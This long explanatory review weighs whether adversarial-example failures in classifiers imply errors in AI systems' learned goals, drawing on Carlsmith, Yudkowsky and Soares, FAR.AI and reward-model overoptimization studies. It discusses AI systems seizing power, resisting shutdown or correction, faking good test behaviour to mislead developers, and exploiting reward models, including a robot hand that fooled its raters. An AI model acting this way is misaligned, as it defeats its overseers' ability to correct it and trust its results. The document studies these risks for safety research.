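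Shared errors also weaken a safeguard developers might use, which is to check one model with another. If both learned from similar data, an input that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the other. Nakkiran's bugs did not transfer between models, so a second model would have had a good chance of catching them.

The findings of Ilyas and colleagues therefore suggest that errors in learned goals would follow from the training data rather than occur at random. Researchers could study how the errors arose after the fact, which would help if there were time to do so. The findings give much less reason to think that developers could list the errors before deployment.

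### What the analogy assumes about goals

An image classifier takes in a picture and scores each possible label. An AI system's values can have the same kind of error only if some part of the system works similarly, scoring situations or plans in a way it learned from labelled examples. A reward model does this, but it is less clear that an AI system's own goals do. A chatbot's helpfulness might be a collection of habits with no internal score. Or it might depend on a broad concept of helpfulness that the system learned from enormous amounts of text, with the labelled examples of good behaviour only indicating which concept to apply. That concept could still contain errors, but gaps in the labelled examples would not be the main cause.

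The analogy also holds only if something finds the errors. The panda classifier works well unless an attacker constructs an adversarial picture. In a system that plans, the system's own search can find errors without an attacker, because it is just as likely to select a plan that scores high by mistake as one whose high score is correct. Davis argues that a function which is almost always right on natural inputs is unsafe if it guides an enormous search through unnatural ones. On the spheres, 20 million random points revealed no error, while directed searches of at most 1,000 steps found errors repeatedly. A system that chooses among a few ordinary options is closer to the random test.

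It is also harder to mislead a planner than to fool a classifier. An input fools a classifier once it crosses the boundary between two labels, but a bad outcome misleads a planner only if it scores higher than every good outcome the search finds. Fort's tank shows that this is possible in principle, since the network gave the false label "tank" more confidence than it had given the correct label "tortoise". But an attacker can set every pixel directly, whereas a planner has to bring about its outcome in the world, and it may be unable to achieve many of the strangest high-scoring outcomes.

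Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, thinks adversarial examples suggest that networks don't learn what people want by default. As evidence, Dai said in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that networks put too much weight on fine detail, and that they answer confidently even when that detail and an object's overall shape point to different answers. Another commenter replied that the bias towards fine detail had shrunk in larger models.

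Dai's more important objection is to adversarial training as a remedy. Adversarial training requires a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every altered input. In vision, researchers allow only small changes to the pixels and assume that a slightly altered panda is still a panda. A superintelligence that searches for the best possible future has no such limit, and no similar rule supplies the correct label for a strange future. Developers could ask people to judge each case, but that would be slow and expensive. Dai also suspects that human values make sense only within a small region of possible situations, so people's judgments might have adversarial examples too. When another researcher objected that people should be able to recognize strange cases through explicit reasoning, Dai answered that a wrong argument could still persuade them.

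Dai's objection also limits the analogy between perception and goals. If values have no equivalent of a tiny change that keeps the right answer the same, then the finding that errors lie very close to ordinary pictures has no clear counterpart for goals. That still leaves the more general claim that a function learned from examples can be badly wrong on inputs where the examples did not determine the right answer, and that a strong search may find those inputs. This claim is weaker than Fort's, but it is enough to make it risky for a powerful planner to optimize a learned score.

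Christiano also replied in 2018 that developers would keep training a system on the strange inputs its own activity produced, rather than stop after training it on normal ones. This should work well for frequent, mild errors, provided that people can recognise a bad result. Christiano agreed that it would not be enough for a rare error that disables the correction mechanism, such as a decision to dismantle it. For such cases, Christiano hoped to train systems to stay well clear of anything irreversible, which would not require them to match human judgment exactly everywhere else.

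## The view that imperfect learned motives can still be reliable enough

Christiano hoped that a system could avoid irreversible actions without matching human judgment everywhere else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar hope at length in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He accepts much of what pessimists believe about learned goals, and thinks it quite plausible that training leaves an AI system with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward. But he denies that this alone leads to disaster.

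Carlsmith is responding to the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he reconstructs it, AI systems trained by current methods will have strange drives, the world that best satisfies those drives will be worthless by human standards, and a superintelligent system will be able to take over and create that world. He objects that strange drives guarantee only that a system will behave oddly on some possible inputs. A catastrophe requires the system to behave oddly on an input it actually receives, when it has a real chance to seize power, and the odd behaviour has to be a bid for power rather than, say, a stream of nonsense.

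He uses "human-like" to describe motives built from human concepts, whatever those motives aim at. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched people's.

### Cat pictures and instructions

Carlsmith compares two tasks. In one, a system identifies all the pictures in a set that contain cats, then chooses one of them. In the other, it identifies all the possible actions in a set that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions, then chooses one of them. He thinks engineers can already train a network on limited but accurate examples of the cat task and get very good, though imperfect, results on unfamiliar pictures. He suspects the same is true of the instruction task.

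He accepts that adversarial examples show that networks classify pictures differently from humans. But the way a network handles a photograph doctored by an attacker is poor evidence of how it will handle an unusual photograph that somebody happens to take. A network can misclassify a doctored photograph of a panda and still be reliable enough for real use, even outside its training data.

The comparison is about what a system chooses, since the argument that a superintelligence "knows but doesn't care" already assumes that it could work out which actions fit the instructions. Carlsmith asks whether a system that chooses such actions in training, without intending to mislead its testers, will keep choosing them elsewhere.

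He says he is not an expert on the evidence about image classifiers, and he gives no error rates. The spheres experiment by Gilmer and colleagues supports part of his claim, since it showed that a classifier can have many hidden errors that almost never show up by chance. But this is reassuring only if nothing in the system's situation steers it towards those errors.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

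Carlsmith's other main example compares two otherwise identical AI systems. One is motivated by the human concept of honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept. Both behave honestly in every training and test case, and neither is faking, but schmonesty departs from honesty in some other cases.

Suppose the honest system is safe partly because it won't lie, even to gain power. Suppose also that it doesn't look for a technically honest way to take over, build other systems to lie for it, or become so afraid of lying that it is useless. Carlsmith argues that replacing honesty with schmonesty might not make the system dangerous, because the two concepts could still agree in the new cases that matter. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about honesty in some far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to lie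 in it.

The example shows that a slightly wrong concept can be safe, but not how often it will be. Bob and Sally's similar brains and upbringings give us a reason to expect them to agree in new cases, which we don't have for a trained network. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is a question of degree whether the tolerance for differences between people's concepts extends to AI. In CoinRun, "go right" was a kind of schmonesty, and it led to different behavior from "get the coin" after a change that a person would hardly call exotic.

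### Refusing an action and maximizing an outcome

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he wants to build corrigible AI, which here means roughly a system whose values are imperfect but which follows instructions and does not resist shutdown or retraining. Arguments that an AI's values must be exactly right usually concern what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, a system that reshapes the whole future to fit its values. Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong sovereign would be a disaster and that current methods can't produce a good one.

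Such a system would rule out certain actions, as a person of strict principle refuses to lie. That person won't lie today even if honesty now leads to five lies later, whereas someone trying to minimize lying would tell one lie to prevent the five. Carlsmith compares applying a rule of this kind to recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, and pursuing an outcome to constructing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat may be good enough for recognition but not for construction, because construction involves searching for whatever image scores highest by that concept.

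Carlsmith adds that a search for the most honest action would be less dangerous than a search for the best future. The most honest action might differ a great deal from the "schmonest" one, which a slightly wrong concept of honesty would pick, without either being an attempt to take over the world. But a system searching for the best future would have a reason to take control even if its long-term values were perfect, because power helps with almost any long-term outcome. Carlsmith has seen arguments, which he considers underdeveloped, that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules about accepting correction lead to catastrophe.

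However, people also want AI systems to achieve things, sometimes over years, and Carlsmith concedes that at least some systems will have to. A system might have 1,000 possible actions, of which 100 break its instructions, and a filter that blocks all but one of those 100. If the system then chose at random, it would take the remaining forbidden action about once in 900 attempts. But a system trying to achieve something chooses the most effective action, and breaking the rules is often effective. If the forbidden action is the most effective one left, the system will take it every time. In the cat task, a dog mislabelled as a cat has no such advantage over the other options.

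This problem is usually called the "nearest unblocked neighbour", and Carlsmith regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigible AI. The other is how much weight to give the rules. With too little, the system will break them when the stakes are high, and with too much, it will be too cautious to be useful. But he thinks both problems would arise even in a system with perfectly human concepts, so they are not specific to strange motives. That is fair, but a strange concept probably leaves gaps where people would not think to look.

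Other writers doubt that rules and goals can coexist at all. According to *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, exceptions that make an AI suspend its problem-solving when programmers correct it are "far more fragile and delicate" than a unified set of dispositions. Max Harms of MIRI goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, arguing that the only safe design defers entirely to its human operators and has no views of its own about how the world should be. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also favoured a single goal of empowering the people in charge. They expected that a system trained on tasks in the ordinary way would follow its rules only superficially and treat an order to stop as an obstacle.

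### Counting the good cases

Carlsmith thinks people who worry about alignment often count evidence on one side only. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in 2023 under the name Sydney, they took it as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't take the scarcity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. Similarly, they learn from bad behaviour in new conditions but not from good behaviour. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related complaint about the book's use of evidence.

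The complaint relies on the fact that if an observation would make a hypothesis more likely, failing to make that observation must make it less likely. But the two changes can differ in size. Suppose a new chatbot has a 20% chance of a Sydney-like episode if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if alignment is easy. An episode then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 4, while a chatbot without one multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so it would take about eight chatbots without an episode to offset one that had an episode.

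One commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had not expected failures so early and were already so pessimistic that the failures barely changed their minds. The commenter argued that good behaviour doesn't reassure them much either, because a system that cared only about reward would also behave well while it could not escape control. Carlsmith allows that people may use the incidents only as illustrations. But Yudkowsky and Soares call the weirdness "evidence that their actual pursuits aren't our intended pursuits" in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, also on the book's website.

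A single adversarial image of a panda refutes the claim that a network sees exactly as people do, however many other images the network labels correctly. Similarly, a few clear cases could show that a system's motives are not exactly the intended ones. But the case for catastrophe depends on an estimate of how often the system will fail, or how badly, and that estimate has to include the successes, especially when people have gone looking for the failures.

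Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. The misconduct he knew of mostly served recognisable goals, such as finishing a task. He added that this could change quickly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Carlsmith is very worried that an advanced AI might do well on tests in order to mislead its makers, which nobody suspects of an image classifier. He sets this possibility aside when he compares the two tasks. His earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes preventing such deception as probably the hardest part of the problem. It also leaves little room for error, because a system that sometimes disobeys harmless instructions may still refuse to seize power, while one that is waiting for a chance to seize power will take it.

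Developers can't safely give even an honest system a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to predict its behaviour from safer tests. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with access to a button for extra computing power. The button would help with most tasks, but the developers train the system never to press it. They want to know whether it will still refuse when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and then test the system on them. If it still refuses to press the button, they can be fairly confident that it will refuse with Dolphins fans too.

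Carlsmith concedes that an AI's first real chance to gain power may be unlike any situation developers can test beforehand. Strange motives also make its behavior harder to predict, because people can't ask themselves what they would do in its place. Although he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls relying on such systems extremely dangerous. He places most of his hope in systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

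Yudkowsky and Soares do not think good behaviour in ordinary cases would last. They argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would have so many more options and could invent new ones. They compare this to food, since almost everything people now eat would have been an extreme option for their ancestors. They also cite a theorem from linear programming, that a linear function over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, and argue by analogy that the best solution to a problem tends to be an extreme one. Carlsmith finds this argument much too sketchy to establish that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures.

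He also doubts that the change in conditions has to be so large. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then retest it at its new level before giving it any. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If the system couldn't tell which cases were in the sample, its dangerous opportunities would look just like its training. This would deal with unfamiliar inputs if the developers could judge the system's work correctly. But competition may leave little time for such care.

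### How reliable is reliable enough?

Carlsmith says the standard should be "radically higher" for AI that might destroy the world than for image models, but he doesn't give a figure. In a rough calculation, a figure would depend on the number of decisions in which a system has a real opportunity to seize power (*N*), the chance that it departs from its instructions in any one of them (*e*), the share of those departures that are bids for power (*q*), and the chance that a bid succeeds (*s*). If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one successful bid is 1 − (1 − *eqs*)ᴺ.

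The cat comparison is about *e*, while the argument about error tolerance is a reason to expect a low *q*. Carlsmith also wants developers to restrict what AI systems can do, which would reduce *N* and *s*.

The accuracy of an ordinary image classifier would not be enough unless the other terms were very small. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues misclassified 4.7% of ordinary test pictures. Suppose an AI system departed from its instructions at that rate, one departure in 1,000 was a bid for power, and one bid in ten succeeded. The chance of a takeover would be about 37% after 100,000 such decisions and 99% after a million. Keeping it below 1% over a million decisions would require *eqs* to be at most about one in 100 million, and showing by testing that the rate is that low is a separate problem.

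The assumption that copies fail independently is also doubtful. Carlsmith expects that if some copies of a model go rogue on especially weird inputs, people will be able to mobilize the vast majority of the others to help. That depends on how often copies fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy fails, but practically no chance that half of them do. If the copies always fail together, the average error rate is the same, but there is a 99.9% chance that none fails and a 0.1% chance that all do, leaving none to help.

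Copies of one model have identical weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Their failures stay separate only as long as they receive different inputs. Carlsmith's expectation is reasonable for unusual inputs that only a few copies receive, but less so for a change that reaches every copy at once, such as new standing instructions.

Independent failures would be more dangerous than shared ones if one copy could seize power alone, because a single failure would be enough. If a takeover required many copies, the greater danger would be an error they all made together.

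## The view that perception failures matter when a learned model defines or checks the goal

Suppose engineers train a driving system in simulation and penalize it heavily whenever a learned detector registers a collision with a pedestrian. The detector relies partly on upright posture, so it misses people who are lying in the road. The driving system may recognize those people every time, but training never penalizes it for hitting them, and even rewards it if driving straight on saves time. The detector's perception failure thus becomes an error in the goal the driving system learns.

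On this view, perception failures sometimes cause goal failures, and people who argue about whether the two are alike overlook those cases. The effect depends on how the faulty model is used. A faulty detector could change what a car learns to pursue if it scored the car's driving during training. In a finished car, the same detector might cause a crash, but it would not change what the car had learned to pursue. Developers train chatbots with learned scorers, so researchers can measure how much damage the scorers' errors do.

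### How developers build and use a reward model

People can't rate every response a chatbot produces in training, so developers train a reward model to predict their ratings. They usually start with a language model and add an output that gives a single score. Then they show people a prompt *x* with two responses and ask which is better. Let *r(x, y)* be the model's score for response *y*, *y₁* the response people chose, and *y₂* the one they rejected. Training maximizes the average of log *σ*(*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*). The function *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people will choose the first response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

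A reward model is a classifier that sorts responses into better and worse, and it can go wrong as other classifiers do. If people chose the longer response more often, length helps predict their choices, so the network will probably use it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect such errors. Training sets are usually small because human judgments are expensive, and the model must then score a much wider range of text than it learned from.

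Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the chatbot itself to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF builds the reward model's errors into the chatbot, where they remain after developers stop using the reward model. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its original behaviour.

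### FAR.AI's argument about helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, extended this concern to most plans for aligning powerful AI. Such plans usually involve a main system, which acts in the world, and "helper" models that train or check it. FAR.AI expected the helpers to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because it knew of no learned system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Even superhuman Go programs had lost to adversarial opponents. If the main system exploited the helpers' errors, the plan would fail.

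FAR.AI rated several training schemes by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper, and by how much incentive it would have:

| Scheme | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted supervision, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
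| Imitation, then amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal, because a high score that results from the helper's mistake counts as much as any other. The main system doesn't need to intend to exploit the mistake. FAR.AI noted that the "adversary" may be only a simple optimization process such as gradient descent, which raises the score by any available means.

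In imitation, training only rewards the system for matching what people did, and the usual failure is that it copies the examples too closely. But imitation can only reach around human performance. Amplification is meant to go further by dividing a hard question among copies of an imitator. The copies have no incentive to send each other questions that would cause a mistake, but they would have a lot of information about their own weaknesses, and one bad answer could cause errors in the others.

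A tool that only checks the finished system gives it no training signal. However, FAR.AI doubted that a company would throw away a very expensive system because of one failed check. The company would more likely adjust the training and try again. Repeating this until a system passes amounts to searching for the tool's errors, even if the developers don't mean to. For example, if every attempt produces a bad system and the check misses a bad system 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one bad system passes.

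The ratings were FAR.AI's own guesses. It also guessed when AI systems would be robust enough that attackers could not exploit them to cause a catastrophe, giving a 20% chance that this would happen before AI transformed the world, 45% afterwards, and 35% never. It gave little evidence about reward models in particular. It mentioned that they gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to use the penalty for drift. Researchers have since tested reward models much more thoroughly.

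### Rewriting the text without changing the meaning

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, a standard test. Seven scored each response, and the other three were language models that read both responses and picked one. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers altered the items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. For example, they paraphrased the text, added typos, put ten quotation marks on each side, or translated it into Spanish and back five times. One of the more adversarial alterations added the comment "# bad" after every line of the better computer program and "# good" after every line of the worse one.

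All the models lost accuracy, and on some alterations they did worse than guessing. The model that scored highest of the seven on the original items was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 alterations. Wu and colleagues had not searched for the weaknesses of any particular model, and they expected a targeted attack to cause larger drops.

One alteration also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the better response always put its final answer in a box and the worse one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. High accuracy on the original items therefore did not show whether a model recognised correct answers or relied partly on the boxes, much as success on CoinRun's training levels did not show whether an agent had learned to "get the coin" or "go right".

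The team also tried to fix the problem. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another with an extra term, *α*(*r(x, y)* − *r(x, ỹ)*)², which penalizes it for giving a response *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ* different scores. They set *α* to 10. The two models had the following accuracy before and after the alterations:

| Type of item | Standard training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
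| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The paraphrases also made the model more robust to alterations that were nothing like paraphrases, which suggests that developers don't need to foresee every kind of misreading. When each of the two models chose the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the robust model's choice up to 59% of the time. But the robust model was less accurate on the original items, and on safety items it was also less accurate after the alterations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), by other researchers, used the benchmark to compare a new training method, CROME, with two alternatives on models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

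These tests show that reward models incorrectly score text very similar to text they score correctly. They don't show how much this affects a chatbot trained on the scores, which depends on whether training leads it to produce text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

### What a search for high scores does

A classifier in a car makes errors only as often as the inputs that cause them come up on the road. Best-of-*n* sampling, in which a chatbot writes *n* responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, selects for the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly rates one response in 10,000 as superb. The chance that the chatbot keeps such a response is 0.01% if it writes one response, about 9.5% if it writes 1,000, and 99.8% if it writes 60,000, even though the reward model's error rate is the same in all three cases.

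Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They optimized a chatbot against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. As the optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

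To measure optimization pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the optimized system gives responses with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-*n*, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the gold score closely followed

*R(d)* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where the starting score counts as zero. The constant *a* is the rate at which quality first improves, and *b* determines how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement.

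Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1. True quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 5, with a value of 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. It falls back to zero at *d* = 10, and beyond that the responses are worse than they would be with no optimization. The largest experiment, with 60,000 responses, reached a *d* of about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion responses. The researchers chose the formula when they had results only for *n* up to 1,000, then tested it with the larger experiment. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula fitted better, *R(d)* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

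Ordinary noise in the scores would not be enough to explain the fall in quality. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. A harder search is then inefficient but still finds better responses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. This is the same kind of failure as a classifier's error on an unfamiliar scene, and the *b* in the formula roughly measures how much it lowers quality.

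Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, and more data generally helped too. A larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy more, which is mildly reassuring. Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They warn that a more capable system might manipulate its reward model on purpose, and that their formulas might then no longer hold. They also point out that the gold model is only a substitute for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

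Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The problem remains, because training still pushes the chatbot towards responses that the comparisons don't cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the responses of such chatbots and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

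*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached, measured on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, grew roughly in line with √(log *M*). In the main experiment, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. A curve based on log *M* fit almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was clearly very slow. If √(log *M*) is right in its simplest form, 500 times as much data raised the achievable gain by only about 40%.

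The theory behind the experiment implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only in proportion to log *M*. To double the amount of safe optimization, they would need to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The theory also helps to explain why quality falls rather than levelling off. Aouad and colleagues consider an ideal scorer that scores each response at its expected quality given the data, so a response the data give no information about gets an average score. Searching against this scorer eventually stops helping, but it never makes the expected result worse. Real reward models do worse because they give some unfamiliar responses very high scores that the data do not justify.

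### Whether people can correct the scores in time

Christiano's proposal to keep training a system on the strange inputs that its own activity produces also applies to reward models. If developers keep collecting human judgments of the chatbot's latest responses, the reward model only has to be right about texts that the current chatbot is likely to write. Developers then have to pay for extra labels because the reward model isn't robust, but this weakness isn't especially dangerous. Companies also have good commercial reasons to pay for the labels, since users don't want a chatbot that writes gibberish.

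Gao and colleagues estimated how much this would help in reinforcement learning. If developers cover the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final score rises by *bd* log *k*, provided that *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from the part of the formula that describes failures on unfamiliar responses. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found does not settle how well this would work. Their theory assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, and new comparisons that target the chatbot's latest output should be more useful.

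FAR.AI agreed that correction seems fairly easy as long as people are not fooled and respond in time. Both conditions can fail. If each misreading needs its own correction, the number of labels needed could grow much faster than people can supply them, especially when training aims at abilities that no person has. People can also share the reward model's error. In one experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to only appear to grasp a ball, and its human raters approved. This kind of failure is more worrying than gibberish because people can mistake it for success.

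### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses image generators to argue that learned values might be good enough. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because an AI whose values left out just one thing, such as boredom, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks trained on photographs generate faces with noses. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo on a website of generated portraits, but almost none of the faces there looked obviously misshapen.

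A person who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. A network trained on a lot of data should instead make many small errors, and Grace could not think of a small error in values that would be disastrous. Grace made an exception for systems that only pretend to have the values their developers intended.

Critics replied that generating a face and scoring one are different tasks. A generator produces typical examples of what it has seen, but developers would use a model of human values to choose between plans. The fair comparison is therefore a network that scores how face-like a picture is, combined with a search for the highest-scoring picture. The critics expected that picture to look nothing like a human face. Similarly, someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to judge essays, not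 just the ability to write many typical ones. People are also nearly perfect at recognising faces but can misjudge plans, so their labels for plans would contain errors from the start.

Defenders of Grace's argument answered that a planner need not maximize a score, just as nobody generates faces that way. It could generate plans like those people make and use the score only to favour the better ones, much as an image generator follows a prompt while keeping its pictures realistic. They also distinguished wanting something from wanting a high score for it. A person who wants to have fun at the weekend can make plans without searching for whichever plan would seem the most fun. Grace adds an economic reason to expect systems that stop short of maximizing, which is that customers will often prefer them if maximizers tend to cause harm.

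The critics responded that staying close to typical examples reduces quality. It works for faces because the training pictures contain many of them. The critics predicted that a generator trained on pictures without any faces, then steered with a face scorer, would struggle to produce a normal face. A generator might have the same trouble producing a plan to do something nobody has done before.

The formula from Gao and colleagues shows how both sides could be right about different systems. The reward model's errors cancel a share *bd*/*a* of the improvement that *a* alone would give. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, that share is a tenth at *d* = 1 (roughly the best of six responses), half at *d* = 5, and all of it at *d* = 10. A system that drafts emails can keep *d* low, where Grace's portraits are a good guide. A system that has to invent a new technology may have to go much further from anything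 in its training data, in which case the quality of typical samples is a poor guide to the plan it will choose. Grace's evidence makes it less likely that learned values will lack an important part, but it does not show that a strong search guided by those values would find good plans.

### Where the link holds

A perception failure can lead directly to a wrong goal when two conditions hold. The first is that developers use a learned model to supply the training signal or to choose which systems to keep. The second is that optimisation against that model is strong enough to find its errors before people correct them. RLHF meets the first condition by design. How often it meets the second depends on how far developers push the training, how much data they have and whether people can recognise a bad result.

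Most of the perception failures that make the news do not meet the first condition. The Cruise collision software's mistaken output was not used to train anything, and the panda classifier only labelled pictures. Such failures show that learned models can have hidden errors, which is a reason to worry about learned scorers too, but direct tests of reward models now provide better evidence about those models.

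The link also doesn't apply when a program can compute the reward exactly. A game can register whether the agent has reached a coin, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof, without interpreting images or judging writing. The developers may still have chosen the wrong thing to reward, but not because a model misread its input.

But the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from an exact reward, so even a perfect reward model would remove only one cause of wrong goals.

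An imperfect reward model also does not determine which wrong goal a system will learn, whether or not the system comes to seek reward for its own sake. The driver in the opening example might learn that people lying in the road don't matter. Or it might learn to avoid all people, because that simpler rule also scores well in nearly all of its training. Even engineers who knew every mistake the detector made would still have to find out what the driver had learned from them.

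## Whether a perception error can be told apart from a wrong goal

Suppose the driving system that learned from the faulty detector hits someone lying in the road. It may have mistaken the person for empty road, or it may have recognised a person and had no reason to stop. The crash would look the same either way. People who regard perception failures as lapses of skill need a way to tell these cases apart, because their view depends on separating such lapses from wrong goals, but those who think learned goals and learned perception go wrong in the same way would not be surprised if many failures fitted both descriptions.

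### Two formal definitions

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing what a model could do with what it does. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any tuning, the behaviour can be viewed as doing some task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

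An example from Shah and colleagues shows how hard their definition of goal misgeneralization is to apply. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When the user then asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. Shah and colleagues say Gopher had the goal of asking at least one question. But its behavior could also be described as misreading the input by mistaking a number for an unknown.

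If a little tuning would stop Gopher's question, their definition favours attributing the question to a wrong goal, because Gopher would then count as capable of the intended task. The same reasoning would apply to many perception errors. If engineers can quickly tune a detector to recognise people who are lying down, the detector already counts as capable of recognising them, and its mistakes start to look like the pursuit of a different task. Whether a failure counts as a perception error or a wrong goal therefore depends partly on how easy it is to fix.

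Langosco and colleagues use a different test, adapted from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). People describe a device by listing what it does in each situation, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, the description "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, even if the network picks its moves without looking ahead.

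To turn this into a calculation, let *τ* be a trajectory, meaning the record of what a system did. The probability of that record if the system is an agent is

*A(τ)* = Σ *p(τ | R) w(R)*,

where the sum covers every reward function *R* under consideration, *w(R)* is how plausible that reward was beforehand, and *p(τ | R)* is the chance that a system pursuing *R* would act this way. The probability if it is a device is

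*D(τ)* = Σ *p(τ | d) w(d)*,

with the sum over fixed rules of behaviour *d*. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the system is an agent is *A*/(*A* + *D*). Langosco and colleagues say that a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in a new environment and *A* is on average larger than *D*.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid maze. One simulated policy walked efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. Its negative log probability was 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it was almost certainly an agent according to the formula. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. Its figures were 72 and 69, which gave it about a 7% chance of being an agent. They admit the method is hard to use outside such small worlds, because nobody has a good list of possible goals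 with their prior probabilities, and the sums soon become too large to compute.

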